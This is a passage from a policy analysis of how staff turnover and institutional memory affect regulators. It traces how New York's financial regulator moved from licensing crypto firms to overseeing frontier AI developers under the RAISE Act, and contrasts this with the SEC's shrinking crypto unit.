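US civil service law protects career officials from most of the effects of elections. New mayors in Brazil have far more freedom to replace staff. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compares Brazilian towns where a new party narrowly won the mayor's office with towns where it narrowly lost. This method, called regression discontinuity, comes closer to an experiment than any of the American studies, because such towns should be alike on average except for the election result.

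Where a new party took over, the town hall appointed new managers and ordinary staff in several services. *Political Turnover and Bureaucratic Disruption*, an earlier version of the study, found that the share of new employees rose by 11 percentage points, with the hiring concentrated in the first few months. Test scores in the town's own schools were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower, which would move an average pupil down two or three places in a class of a hundred. Scores in local schools outside the mayor's control didn't change, so a general upheaval in the town is an unlikely explanation. A 2023 replication, *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, reproduced the main results with minor computational differences.

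The effect is modest and has several sources. New staff may be less able as well as less experienced, and replacing staff disrupts the school year. Toral (2024) reports in *Turnover* that losing governments also reshuffle officials before leaving office, so some of the disruption begins before the new mayor arrives. Schools notice failure sooner than most regulators do, because their pupils sit exams. If a licensing office lost the same share of its staff, the damage might go undetected for several years.

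### When some turnover helps

Some studies link moderate turnover to better performance. Kenneth Meier and Alisa Hicklin (2007) looked at teacher turnover in several hundred Texas school districts. Districts with more turnover had worse results on the basic state exam. Results on a harder goal, getting pupils to college-ready scores, improved as turnover rose to a moderate level and worsened beyond it. Sungjoo Lee's *Employee Turnover and Organizational Performance in U.S. Federal Agencies* (published online in 2017) reports a similar hump-shaped pattern for federal agencies.

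The usual explanation is that newcomers bring ideas and question habits, which helps more on difficult tasks than on routine ones, and that some of the people who leave were not good at the job. Consistent with this, George Boyne and colleagues (2011) found that replacing top managers in English local government tended to help councils that had been performing badly and hurt those that had been performing well.

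These curves are harder to trust than the Brazilian result. Bad management drives people away, so turnover may be a result of poor performance rather than a cause, and a hump can appear or disappear with the choice of performance measure. Still, the distinction between routine and difficult tasks seems useful for AI. Long-serving staff should be better at collecting safety frameworks, but an agency that has to judge those frameworks may gain from some staff with no regulatory experience.

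### How fast organisations forget

Economists and management researchers have tried to measure forgetting directly, mostly in factories, where it shows up as extra hours of labour. American shipyards built more than 2,700 Liberty ships, cargo vessels of a standard design, during the Second World War. The hours needed per ship fell as each yard gained experience. The standard way to model this assumes that every ship a yard has ever built adds equally to its skill. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple, in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), let old experience fade:

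knowledge this month = λ × knowledge last month + this month's output

"The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings" (1990), a study of wartime shipyards, estimated that a yard kept about 75 percent of its knowledge from one month to the next. At that rate, a yard that stopped building would have kept only about 3 percent after a year. The study also found that yards that opened later started out more productive than the early yards had, but gained little from what other yards learned once they were running. If agencies behave similarly, a new AI office would gain more from studying older regulators before it opens than from watching them afterwards.

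The famous 3 percent figure may be wrong. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, rebuilt the data from primary records in the National Archives, which let him account for changes in what each yard was producing. His estimates of forgetting were much smaller and "may well be zero". Studies of agencies could also mistake changes in the work for forgetting, since an office that slows down may have moved on to harder cases.

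Lanier Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), studied Lockheed's production of about 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners. He found that the labour needed per plane rose during part of the programme. He estimated that Lockheed retained about 96 percent of its experience from one month to the next, so it would have lost roughly 39 percent in a year without production. Experience with one version of the aircraft also carried over only partly to the next. That is discouraging for the transfer of regulatory experience, because two versions of the same airliner have far more in common than a crypto exchange has with an AI laboratory.

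All three estimates treat the firm as a single store of knowledge, so they can't distinguish between knowledge lost because workers forgot and knowledge lost because workers left. In *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, David and Brachet (2011) used records of every trauma-related ambulance run in Mississippi from 1991 to 2005 to link performance to individual paramedics. They estimated how much paramedics' skills faded when they didn't use them, and how much a company lost when an experienced paramedic was replaced by a new one. Turnover accounted for about twice as much organizational forgetting as fading skills did.

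David and Brachet use separate retention rates for the experience of people who stay, λ, and people who have left, γ, which may be lower. If γ is zero, an official's knowledge disappears when they leave, and if γ equals λ, the organisation keeps a leaver's knowledge as well as that of its current staff. The earlier industrial studies lacked records of individual workers, so they had to assume that the two rates were equal. For a regulator, γ is a fair definition of institutional memory because it is high if people write down their reasons, turn lessons into rules and train their successors.

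### How far an agency resembles a factory

A factory repeats the same task hundreds of times and can count the hours it takes. Research on individual skill suggests that people lose fixed sequences of steps faster than most other abilities, and that speed fades faster than accuracy. Much of a regulator's knowledge is instead about statutes, precedents and how particular companies behave, and a good deal of it is on paper, where it remains available even if nobody reads it for a year. This is a reason to expect agencies to forget more slowly than shipyards. Among the four waves, a city's scooter permits may be the closest thing to a production line because they come round every year.

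Ambulance work has more in common with regulation, since it is a public-facing service that depends on individual judgement. But dispatchers send the nearest crew, so the company can rarely assign a case to the person who knows most about it. An agency usually can, and it can also have a colleague check the work. David and Brachet's results may therefore overstate what an agency loses with each departure.

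However, an agency's knowledge can go unused for much longer than a factory's. Lockheed built planes every year of the programme, but an office that settled a dispute over drone registration in 2015 may have had no reason to think about registering a new technology until a decade later. In the equation above, new experience replaces knowledge that fades, so an agency's knowledge shrinks when it has no new cases. Crypto supervisors have handled cases steadily since the first licences, so their knowledge should be fresher than that of officials whose dispute ended.

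### The arithmetic of a departing team

If a fraction q of a team leaves every year, the share of the original team remaining after t years is (1 - q)^t. At 6 percent a year, close to the federal average that Bolton and colleagues report, 54 percent remain after ten years, compared with only 20 percent at 15 percent a year. The table also applies the formula to their rates for mid-level specialists and senior executives.

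| Share leaving each year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Left after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4% (grades 13 to 15) | 80% | 64% | 51% |
| 6% (about the average for all staff) | 73% | 54% | 40% |
| 8% (senior executives) | 66% | 43% | 29% |
| 15% (illustration of a high rate) | 44% | 20% | 9% |

By this measure, a federal team that worked on drone rules in 2015 would have lost a little under half its members by 2025, assuming no shock. The loss would be smallest among specialists. Agencies that lost many staff would mostly have to rely on what those people left behind.

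The formula applies the same exit rate to everyone, although people tend to leave early in a job or at retirement and less often in between. If half the team has an exit rate of 2 percent a year and the other half 10 percent, 58 percent of the team remains after ten years, compared with 54 percent if everyone had the average rate of 6 percent. A team with a core of committed people therefore keeps more of its members than its average exit rate implies.

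It also treats departures as independent, but colleagues may leave together. A unit's head may take a job at a law firm and hire two colleagues, or a reorganisation may scatter the whole group in a week. This matters because an agency often needs only one person who remembers. Suppose five officials know the reasons for a rule's wording. If departures are independent, the chance that all five have gone after ten years is about 2 percent at an annual exit rate of 6 percent, and about one in three at 15 percent. Both figures are higher if the officials tend to leave together.

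The people who remain may have moved to unrelated work, which the federal records can't show, and their knowledge may be out of date. However, the formula also assumes that γ is zero. An agency that keeps good files and pairs new staff with experienced ones retains part of what each leaver knew, so it is better off than the table suggests. Which omission matters most probably varies by agency.

### The federal departures of 2025

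Rates like these are from normal years, and 2025 was unusual. The second Trump administration set out to shrink the federal workforce with a hiring freeze, layoffs and the Deferred Resignation Program, which offered most employees months of paid leave if they agreed to resign. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Workforce’s Toll After a Year of DOGE and Trump* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, put the year's departures at about 317,000. About 24,000 of those were involuntary and 21,000 were early retirements or buyouts. OPM classed 129,000 as routine attrition.

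The Pew Research Center calculated from government data that employment fell by a net 238,000, or 10.3 percent. That implies a starting workforce of about 2.3 million, of whom roughly 14 percent left in a single year. Routine attrition alone was 5.6 percent, close to the historical norm, so the other departures were beyond a normal year's losses.

By January 2026 the federal government had 2,035,344 employees (not counting the Postal Service and some others), the fewest in at least 15 years, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration*. In September 2026 the workforce was still 258,108 smaller than on the day Trump returned to office, according to OPM's *Workforce Changes* data.

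Under the formula, a team that loses 14 percent of its staff in one year and 6 percent in each of the other nine keeps 49 percent after ten years, compared with 54 percent if it loses 6 percent every year. The single shock matters less than the headlines might suggest, because ordinary attrition over the decade removes more people. But this holds only if departures were spread evenly across the staff, which is unlikely under a voluntary resignation scheme. People close to retirement and people with good offers elsewhere had the strongest reasons to accept, and they probably include many of the officials who knew most.

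In *The replacement gap* (2026), the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the civil service, tried to match each person who left under the programme with a new hire in the same occupation and the same part of the same agency. It found 20,557 matches by June 2026, the trade publication MeriTalk reports. Where both jobs were on the standard pay scale or its equivalent, the new employees started on average 1.4 grades lower than the people they were matched with. About 63 percent of all the matched hires had never worked for the federal government. From February to August 2025, agencies hired 8,642 of the matched hires before the experienced employees had formally left, often while people in similar jobs were probably at home on paid leave.

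*Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that OPM disputed the analysis and pointed out that it also showed about 85 percent of those departures without a replacement. Both claims can be true. The agency's point matters if the aim was to save money, but leaving jobs unfilled is bad for institutional memory. Nobody took over the work in 85 percent of cases, and in most of the rest the person who did was new to government. A handover requires the old and new employees to be at work at the same time, but the programme put many experienced people on leave just as their successors arrived, which implies a γ close to zero. The number of true replacements may also be lower than 20,557, because a match by occupation doesn't prove that one person took over another's duties.

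Akram (2026) argues in *The biggest story in the federal workforce cuts isn't how many left* that the cuts changed the government's expertise as well as its size. The totals for 2026 seem calmer. Haddad (2026) calculates in *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year* that between January and August people left at about the usual rate and hiring was about a quarter below normal. But federal attorneys were quitting at nearly twice their highest rate before 2025. This is a particularly bad sign for regulators, because lawyers write the rules, defend them in court and remember which arguments a judge rejected.

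These figures don't cover states or cities, which handled most of the ride-hailing and scooter disputes and now must enforce several of the new AI laws. Former federal employees may even have strengthened some state and city offices, but the federal data don't show where people went.

### Why governments forget

Headcounts can show that people left, but not whether those who stayed could still find out what their predecessors had learned. Researchers have mostly had to ask officials about that. Christopher Pollitt, a scholar of public administration, argued in *Institutional Amnesia: A Paradox of the 'Information Age'* (2000) that governments were becoming worse at recalling and using their own past just as computers made storing information cheap. He blamed constant restructuring, rapid movement of staff between posts, the decline of careful filing and a management culture that valued change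 above experience. The paper was more an essay than an empirical study, and he offered it as a starting point for research.

In *Explaining Institutional Amnesia in Government* (2019), political scientist Alastair Stark used about 100 interviews in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom to identify four causes of institutional amnesia.

One cause of lost institutional memory is organisational churn, which includes restructuring as well as staff turnover. A merger of two departments can break up a team even if nobody resigns, and the new department may not know which of the team's files matter. Another cause is that nobody is accountable for preserving memory. Officials are held accountable for budgets, deadlines and ministers' requests, so they put off writing down what a project taught them. The pace of policymaking makes this worse, because a team with two days to produce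 advice has little time to consult the archive.

The last cause is digital record-keeping. Paper systems often had trained clerks who decided what to keep and where to put it. With email and shared drives, every official has to do this without the training or the time. The information usually still exists, but a new employee doesn't know that it exists or what to search for.

Of the causes Stark identifies, only churn has much to do with people leaving, so an agency with very low turnover could still forget a great deal. If he is right, the retention table overstates the memory of some stable agencies. His explanation also fits the technology waves fairly well. Officials often had to respond to scooters or ride-hailing within weeks, and they plausibly agreed much of what mattered by phone and email. Whether an agency writes lessons-learned reports and makes a named person responsible for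 them would be a better sign of its memory than its exit rate.

Stark's interviewees could describe lessons that they knew their organisation had lost, but not those that everyone had forgotten. Officials may also remember the past as more orderly than it was. Because the study has no comparison group of agencies with good institutional memory, it can't show which of the four causes does the most damage, or whether fixing one would help while the others remained.

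*Institutional Memory as Storytelling* (2020), by Jack Corbett, Dennis Grube and colleagues, disputes the idea that an agency's memory lies only in its files and staff. They studied policies on housing, energy, family violence and justice in the UK, Australia and New Zealand, and concluded that institutional memory is more like a set of stories people tell each other than an archive. Those people work in several departments, charities and companies, so an agency that has lost its files and half its staff may still be able to learn what happened by asking the right outsiders.

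In a technology dispute, some of the best-informed outsiders are the regulated companies, their lobbyists and the former officials they have hired. If a city's transport department has to ask a scooter company why a rule exists, it will get the company's version. Institutional memory that leaves an agency can end up with the companies that the agency regulates, which is how they could come out of a wave of disputes with more capacity than their regulators.

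### Useful forgetting

Some researchers defend institutional amnesia, up to a point. Stark and Brian Head, in *Institutional Amnesia and Public Policy* (2019), treat forgetting as something governments do deliberately as well as by accident. Organisational researchers go further, arguing that an organisation sometimes has to forget before it can learn. Pablo Martin de Holan and Nelson Phillips (2004) studied hotels in Cuba run jointly by local organisations and foreign companies. Staff had to drop established routines before the new ones would work, and the old habits came back when managers neglected this.

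A crypto examiner who, out of habit, checks an AI developer's safety framework only for completeness has fallen into a similar competency trap. The Texas school findings and the slightly better ratings of federal agencies that changed leaders more often are at least consistent with the idea that newcomers help an organisation break such habits.

Staff turnover removes useful knowledge along with bad routines. When an examiner resigns, the agency loses the checklist habit together with the knowledge of which firms hid things and how. Deliberate unlearning requires someone who can identify the bad routine and remember where it came from and why it made sense at the time. An agency that has lost most of its team can't do this well. It may drop a sound rule because nobody recalls the incident behind it, or keep a bad one because nobody dares to change it.

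How much a departure harms an agency also depends on what the agency needs next. David and Brachet point out that when technology changes, old experience loses value anyway, so losing the people who have it does less harm. But whatever the technology, an agency is harmed when it loses an official who knows how to obtain documents from a reluctant company or write an order that survives a lawsuit.

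## Case histories of financial regulators: from cryptocurrency to AI

Two American financial regulators spent years in disputes over cryptocurrency and then took on some responsibility for AI. New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) licensed crypto firms and examined their books, while the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) mostly sued them. Judging by public records, DFS still has much of the capacity it built, but the SEC has given up a good part of its own. Neither agency's crypto work required it to learn how an AI model behaves.

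### A rule in 2015 and a staff after 2021

New York created its Department of Financial Services in 2011 by merging the state's insurance and banking regulators. Its first superintendent, Benjamin Lawsky, held hearings on virtual currency in January 2014 and issued a licensing rule, known as the BitLicense, in June 2015. Firms that store, exchange or transmit virtual currency for New Yorkers must get a licence, which the department can refuse. Applicants pay $5,000, and the department investigates their owners, finances and money-laundering controls. Licensed firms must hold enough capital to satisfy the department, run a cybersecurity programme, submit quarterly financial statements and admit examiners at least once every two years. They also need written approval before launching a materially new product.

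Lawsky left within weeks to start a consulting firm, and several exchanges stopped serving New Yorkers rather than apply for a license. The department had written one of the most detailed crypto rules anywhere, but for years it had very few people to administer it. CoinGeek's *nydfs looking for superintendent with blockchain crypto focus* describes one attempt to fix this, a job advertisement for a deputy superintendent for virtual currency in the new Research and Innovation Division, which licenses crypto firms.

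Adrienne Harris, who became superintendent in August 2021, told legislators that she had found low morale, high turnover, backlogs throughout the department and decades-old computer systems. The crypto unit had "a handful of employees" when she arrived and more than 60 by January 2024, according to Harris (2024), in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2025 Executive Budget*. A year later, Harris (2025), in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2026 Executive Budget*, gave the same figure and said that a crypto regulation had existed when she arrived but that the department still had a lot of work to do to implement it. An agency head asking for money has reasons to describe what she inherited as bleak, but the headcount is specific enough for legislators to check.

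The original dispute therefore created a legal power, but most of the staff came more than six years later. Much of the delay was due to funding. The department gets no money from the state's general fund and relies on annual charges to the firms it supervises, but until 2022 it had no authority to levy these charges on firms that held only a BitLicense. The legislature granted that authority in the April 2022 budget, and the department adopted the fee rule a year later. The budget passed a month before the big crypto failures of 2022 began and seven months before FTX collapsed, so the unit's growth looks more like the slow accumulation of experience than a response to a focusing event.

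Before Harris arrived, the department had never penalised a crypto firm for breaking its virtual currency rules. By January 2024, with the new staff in place, it had collected more than $140 million in penalties from firms including Coinbase and Robinhood Crypto. It also ordered Paxos, a New York trust company, to stop issuing a dollar-backed token that carried the brand of the exchange Binance. Harris credited the new staff with keeping FTX, Voyager and Celsius, which all failed in 2022, from operating in New York, and with returning $2.1 billion in digital assets to customers of Gemini.

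The Gemini case is more ambiguous than the testimony suggests. Gemini was a trust company under the department's supervision when its lending programme froze customers' money in November 2022. The department did well to get the money back, but its supervision had not prevented the freeze. Keeping FTX out is the stronger result, since a licensing office can rarely point to a harm its refusal plausibly prevented. It is also the kind of success an AI regulator would most like to repeat, and it depended on the power to refuse a licence.

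### Who stayed in New York

The head of the crypto unit left in 2023, about two years after the expansion began, but leadership above the unit was more stable. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that Kaitlin Asrow spent four years as executive deputy superintendent for research and innovation, a job that included overseeing the regulation of virtual currency companies. When Harris stepped down, Governor Hochul made Asrow acting superintendent from October 18, 2025, according to Blockworks' *New York DFS chief Adrienne Harris to step down*. So an official who had overseen crypto regulation was running the whole department two months later, when the state gave it responsibility for frontier AI.

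Asrow was still acting head when she testified to the legislature on February 26, 2026 (Asrow, 2026, *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*). Piper and Lewis blamed short time horizons for weaker performance under acting heads, but those horizons may matter less in her case because she already knew the department and the industry.

Federal turnover rates allow a rough estimate of how many of the staff below her will remain. If 6 percent of a 60-person unit left each year after January 2024, about 50 people would remain when the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. At 15 percent a year, about 37 would. Unless something unusual happened, the department should still employ dozens of people who learned to supervise crypto firms during the crash.

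The department was also still recruiting in March 2025, with 213 openings, some of them for virtual currency analysts, and plans to grow to more than 1,400 staff (Orrick, 2025). Harris publicly invited federal financial regulators who had lost their jobs to apply. The state may have gained staff from that year's federal job losses this way, though the invitation doesn't show how many people accepted.

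### How frontier AI reached a financial regulator

Legislators did not design the RAISE Act around the department. The version they passed in June 2025 would have sent developers' safety protocols to the attorney general and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, according to PYMNTS. Hochul signed it in December on condition that lawmakers amend it. The amended law, which she signed on March 27, 2026, placed a new office inside the department, under its superintendent.

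New York therefore started from roughly California's arrangement, emergency managers plus prosecutors, and changed it, evidently because someone in Albany thought a financial regulator would do the job better. Neither of these two explanations for the choice mentions crypto. The law firm Jones Walker points to the department's reputation for aggressive cybersecurity enforcement. When Hochul signed the Act, Asrow described the department as a leader in rules for the "responsible adoption of artificial intelligence by financial services companies", according to News Photos Features' *In Defiance of Trump EO, NYS Governor Hochul Signs Legislation Regulating AI*.

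Her description is accurate, and it also shows the limits of what the department knew. In January 2024 the department proposed guidance on how insurers may use AI to set prices and choose customers. In October 2024 it issued guidance on AI-related cyber risks such as deepfakes. In September 2026 it told banks and insurers that the launch of a powerful new model can be a reason to update their risk assessments, as Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* reports. In each case the department was regulating companies that use AI or have to defend themselves against it. The September advice is the closest to the new job, because officials can't give it sensibly without following what new models can do. But a bank's risk assessment describes the bank, whereas the RAISE Act requires officials to read assessments of the model itself.

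The office also has other work. In January 2026, Hochul proposed an Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) as the state's "central, authoritative body for digital safety and technological governance", and the National Law Review linked the plan to laws on social media, algorithmic pricing, chatbots and AI-generated performers. The amended Act did not name its office, and the state then gave the job to DIGIT. A consumer regulator would find most of those subjects familiar. Frontier AI is the hardest of DIGIT's subjects and will have to compete for staff with problems that generate far more complaints.

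### Which tools came from financial supervision

Much of the RAISE Act's text comes from California's frontier AI law, so New York's additions best show what its own institutions contributed. The law firm Davis Polk identifies several: a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, compared with 15 days in California; a disclosure statement that large developers must file before they operate; a charge to fund the oversight; and the power for a state regulator to make rules. All but the deadline are standard tools of financial supervision.

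| Tool | Crypto firms under the department | Large AI developers under the RAISE Act | Where the AI version came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | A licence the department can refuse or revoke | A disclosure statement, renewed every two years, which needs no approval | Financial supervision, in a weaker form |
| Fees | Annual charges, from 2023 | A share of the full cost of oversight, from the start | Financial supervision |
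| Routine reports | Quarterly financial statements | Quarterly summaries of risk assessments for models used internally | California |
| Incident reports | 72 hours, for cybersecurity events | 72 hours, for critical safety incidents | Definition from California; deadline common in cybersecurity rules |
| Safeguards | Capital and full custody of customers' assets | A safety framework that the developer writes and publishes | California |
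| Examinations | At least once every two years | None | Did not carry over |
| Penalties | The department pursues cases itself | The office handles registration failures; the attorney general handles the rest | Split between two agencies |

The clearest inheritance is the fee on large developers. Under *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), the Act's section on registration, the department divides all the direct and indirect costs of running the law among them. Crypto supervision had no such charge for seven years and was badly understaffed for most of that time. The simplest explanation for the fee is that the department pays for nearly everything this way, though it may also reflect instrumental learning, with officials making sure that the next programme had money from its first day. Either way, DIGIT starts with an advantage the crypto unit lacked, because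 its budget doesn't depend on public alarm about AI lasting until the next budget vote.

The fee carries two risks. It falls on a handful of firms, each of which will have a strong interest in arguing that the office is too large. Developers might also decline to pay while they challenge the law in court. The department has experience billing thousands of financial institutions, which should help with the paperwork but perhaps less with such a dispute.

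Registration is much weaker than licensing, though the two look similar. The Act bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has a current statement on file and has paid its share. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, contacts and owners, and private companies must list everyone with a stake of 5 percent or more. The office publishes a list of filers. Nothing in the section lets the office turn a developer away because its models are dangerous. The department kept FTX out of New York by refusing approval, but it can't refuse an AI company that completes the form.

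The penalties for ignoring the register are small. After a hearing, the office can charge $1,000 for each day without a filing, plus any fees owed. A company that did not file for a year would owe $365,000 in penalties, less than a thousandth of the $500 million in annual revenue that makes a developer "large". For late incident reports, false statements or breaches of a developer's own safety framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million in court for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. By comparison, the department's penalties on a few crypto firms came to more than $140 million in under three years. The crypto staff's experience of negotiating large settlements will be of little use to DIGIT, because the attorney general handles the serious AI cases.

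The legislature's bill had a 72-hour reporting deadline before anyone assigned the law to the department. The department's 2017 cybersecurity rule gives financial firms the same time to report an attack, but the number is common in cybersecurity and privacy law, so the match doesn't show that the legislature borrowed it. The department does bring experience in receiving such reports, including late and evasive ones. That experience should transfer fairly well, because an official who has read hundreds of cyber notices knows what a company leaves out in its first three days.

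The most important difference is that DIGIT lacks the power to examine firms. Crypto examiners can read a firm's records and question its staff. The Act's provisions on transparency, reporting, enforcement and registration require developers only to send summaries, and give DIGIT no right to enter a laboratory, inspect internal records or test a model. DIGIT can make rules, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that these may add reporting duties, including information about an incident after it has happened. DIGIT could use its rulemaking power to ask better questions, but it is doubtful that a power to require reports would support a programme of inspections.

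A financial regulator now administers the Act, but the harms it covers are also far removed from finance. The New York State Senate text excludes lost equity value from the property damage that the Act counts. A collapse in an AI company's share price would therefore not count as harm, though a financial regulator would normally spend months on one.

### A second law that would bring back the examiner

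State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright want to close the gap with a bill they call RAISE Act 2.0, which they introduced at the end of October 2026 (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*). It would require state-licensed independent examiners to evaluate developers' safety practices and risk assessments. It would let DIGIT limit the computing power that developers use for training and for automated AI research when this is necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activities. Developers would also have to report quarterly how much of their AI research they have automated.

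The bill would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, so a well-funded laboratory with no public product would no longer be exempt because of its low revenue. A regulator that has seen financial firms organise their business to avoid a regulatory threshold would recognise the problem.

Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, wants examiners to have the same technical background as company researchers so that they can assess claims "without companies being able to run circles around them". He told the news site StateScoop that outside researchers who looked into the July break-in at Hugging Face had only a few days and limited access to company information. Licensed outside examiners would work more like a company's auditors than like the department's own crypto examiners, who are public employees. DIGIT would still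 need people who can recognize when an examiner is merely compliant.

A limit on computing power resembles some forms of financial supervision. Bank supervisors restrict how fast a weak bank may grow, and the BitLicense lets the department hold up a new product. But a supervisor can measure a bank's capital and has a record of decades of failures linking thin capital to collapse. There is no comparable record of how much computing power makes an AI model dangerous. The legislature's two-year session expires at the end of 2026, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in January.

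### Sending AI reports through a financial network

The most direct attempt to reuse financial infrastructure for AI is the proposal, mentioned earlier, that states share AI safety reports over a platform financial regulators already use. Narayan argues that New York could begin without new legislation, and the legal part of the argument is strong. The Act already lets the office share incident reports and risk summaries with other government bodies at its discretion, and exempts the shared material from New York's public records law.

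State financial regulators have good reason to be comfortable sharing documents. A crypto or money-transfer company often holds licences in dozens of states, so regulators long ago built common systems to avoid each collecting the same paperwork. AI developers are in a similar position, since the same few companies will report to every state that has a frontier AI law.

New York's exemption protects the reports only under New York's law, however. Another state that downloads a copy would have to rely on its own records law to protect it, and a developer's lawyers will raise this before the first report goes out. The reports also don't have to contain much, which limits the benefit of sharing them. Still, a shared channel could help in a way that copying a statute does not. If only one or two states hire someone who can interpret a technical report, the others could at least ask that person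 about the same document.

### Who works at DIGIT

The department lent the new office some of its own staff. Announcing progress on the law in September 2026, Hochul said that department staff with expertise in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on it, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026). The state's technology and homeland security agencies were also helping, and more full-time hires were due in the following weeks and months.

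That list doesn't mention the crypto unit. "Technology regulation" might include people from it, since the same division handled crypto and other financial technology, and a press release probably wouldn't mention a loan of three analysts. But Hochul's office had praised the department's crypto record when Harris left and could easily have mentioned that record here. The crypto unit probably contributed a leader, Asrow, and perhaps some informal help, but no publicly identified member of DIGIT's staff.

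DIGIT's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, came from Theta Lake, a private company where he was head of compliance. Theta Lake sells software that helps companies, many of them financial firms, record and check what their employees communicate. Gilman therefore knows the kind of regulation the department practises from the side of the companies that have to follow it. Spangler reports that he is also a technology lawyer who teaches compliance at Fordham's law school. He adds to DIGIT's expertise in supervising firms, but his published background doesn't include testing AI models for dangerous capabilities.

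There is a stronger case that the attorney general's new AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET) inherited capacity from earlier technology fights. Its leader, Cristy Phillips, came from the office's Economic Justice Division, whose lawyers brought the state's case against the companies behind Tether, a large dollar-linked token. That case ended in an $18.5 million settlement in 2021. It is unclear whether Phillips worked on crypto, but her office has repeatedly forced technology companies to hand over documents and then proved that what they told the public was false.

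*New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that the unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and give technical help to investigators elsewhere in the office. The unit also has to deal with scams, children's use of chatbots and AI-generated intimate images. Hiring was under way in mid-November, a week after DIGIT opened its registration portal and about six weeks before the law takes effect, according to EconoTimes. Both offices will thus face their first reports while they are still being staffed, as the crypto unit did, though neither is likely to have to wait six years.

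The department's work on pharmacy benefit managers, companies that run prescription drug plans for insurers, gives a better idea of how long DIGIT may take. The department gained authority over them in 2022. By February 2025, Harris testified, it had hired more than 25 specialists, written three sets of regulations, registered and licensed every one operating in the state and begun examining them. That is quick for a government agency, and it suggests that the department has become good at setting up new supervisory programmes, whatever the industry. If DIGIT follows the same timetable from March 2026, it will be running properly in about early 2029.

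It may take longer because few people can judge a frontier model's safety tests, and most of them work for the companies that DIGIT regulates or could earn far more there. The department could staff its pharmacy team with people who knew insurance and drug pricing, and its crypto team with specialists in money laundering, fraud, capital and blockchain technology. Most of those skills exist in any large financial centre, and the department already had some of them.

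Measured against the three links, the department did create capacity, though years after the original fight, and it probably retained most of it until AI arrived. Its capacity to handle fees, registration and reports transferred to AI. It had no such capacity for judging models, because crypto supervision never required it. A regulator with sixty crypto specialists may still notice more easily than most when a company's compliance documents are too polished, though it would still have more work to do after that.

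### The SEC's unit grows and shrinks

The SEC set up its Cyber Unit in September 2017, under chairman Jay Clayton, to pursue hacking, market manipulation through false information online, and fraud in the sale of new digital tokens. Two months earlier, the agency had argued in a report that tokens sold by a project called The DAO were securities, which warned many other token sellers that securities law might apply to them too. The unit then brought cases steadily, and by May 2022 the agency credited it with more than 80 crypto enforcement actions and over $2 billion in monetary relief.

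That month the SEC, by then chaired by Gary Gensler, renamed the unit the Crypto Assets and Cyber Unit and added 20 posts, for a total of 50. New York alone would soon have more than 60 people working on crypto, but the staff counts are a poor measure of relative effort, because state examiners visit firms continuously and the SEC's lawyers investigate suspected violations. As in New York, the SEC built capacity several years after the first dispute, though it created the unit before bringing its largest cases.

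In February 2025, a month after President Trump returned to office, the SEC replaced this unit with a Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit of about 30 fraud specialists and lawyers. The new unit's remit begins with fraud that uses AI and machine learning, and also covers hacking, takeovers of brokerage accounts, crypto fraud and companies' cybersecurity disclosures. The unit had about 40 percent fewer people than were planned for its predecessor, and it covered more subjects. Crypto policy went to a separate task force under Commissioner Hester Peirce, a longstanding critic of the agency's crypto lawsuits.

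The agency also pulled back from crypto litigation. A week after announcing the new unit, it dropped its case against Coinbase, the largest American exchange. Newspapers reported that it had moved one of its leading crypto litigators to its information technology office. Personnel records count someone in that position as retained, but the agency has lost their expertise for suing crypto companies.

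The SEC's new leaders remembered the earlier cases well but thought many of them were mistakes, so this loss differs from institutional amnesia. Of the five parts of capacity, political backing disappeared first, and the staff then shrank. New York's crypto unit had no equivalent shock because the same governor has been in office since 2021. Any AI regulator whose mandate one party supports much more than the other could lose capacity in the same way the SEC did.

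The SEC continued to narrow its role in 2026. In March it published an interpretation, which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) joined, that sorted tokens into categories and placed most of the best-known ones outside the definition of a security. The new unit can still pursue fraud involving any category of token if the scheme involves securities somewhere, which makes its crypto work rather similar to its AI work.

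### How far the old laws stretched

The SEC brought its crypto cases under securities statutes from 1933 and 1934. These cover "investment contracts", which the Supreme Court defined in *SEC v. W. J. Howey Co.* in 1946. Howey's company sold strips of a Florida orange grove to buyers who mostly left the company to farm them. The Court held that a contract is a security if people invest money in a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. This test depends on what buyers are promised rather than on the type of product, so lawyers could apply it to a digital token seven decades later.

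The Howey test fitted some tokens well. A company that sells a token to raise money and promises to build a network that will make it valuable is doing much what Howey did. The test fits less well when a buyer on an exchange doesn't know who is selling. In July 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan ruled that Ripple, a payments company, had sold securities when it sold its token directly to institutions, but not when it sold the token anonymously on exchanges. Later that month another judge in the same court rejected that distinction in a case against Terraform Labs. In March 2024 a third judge let most of the case against Coinbase go ahead.

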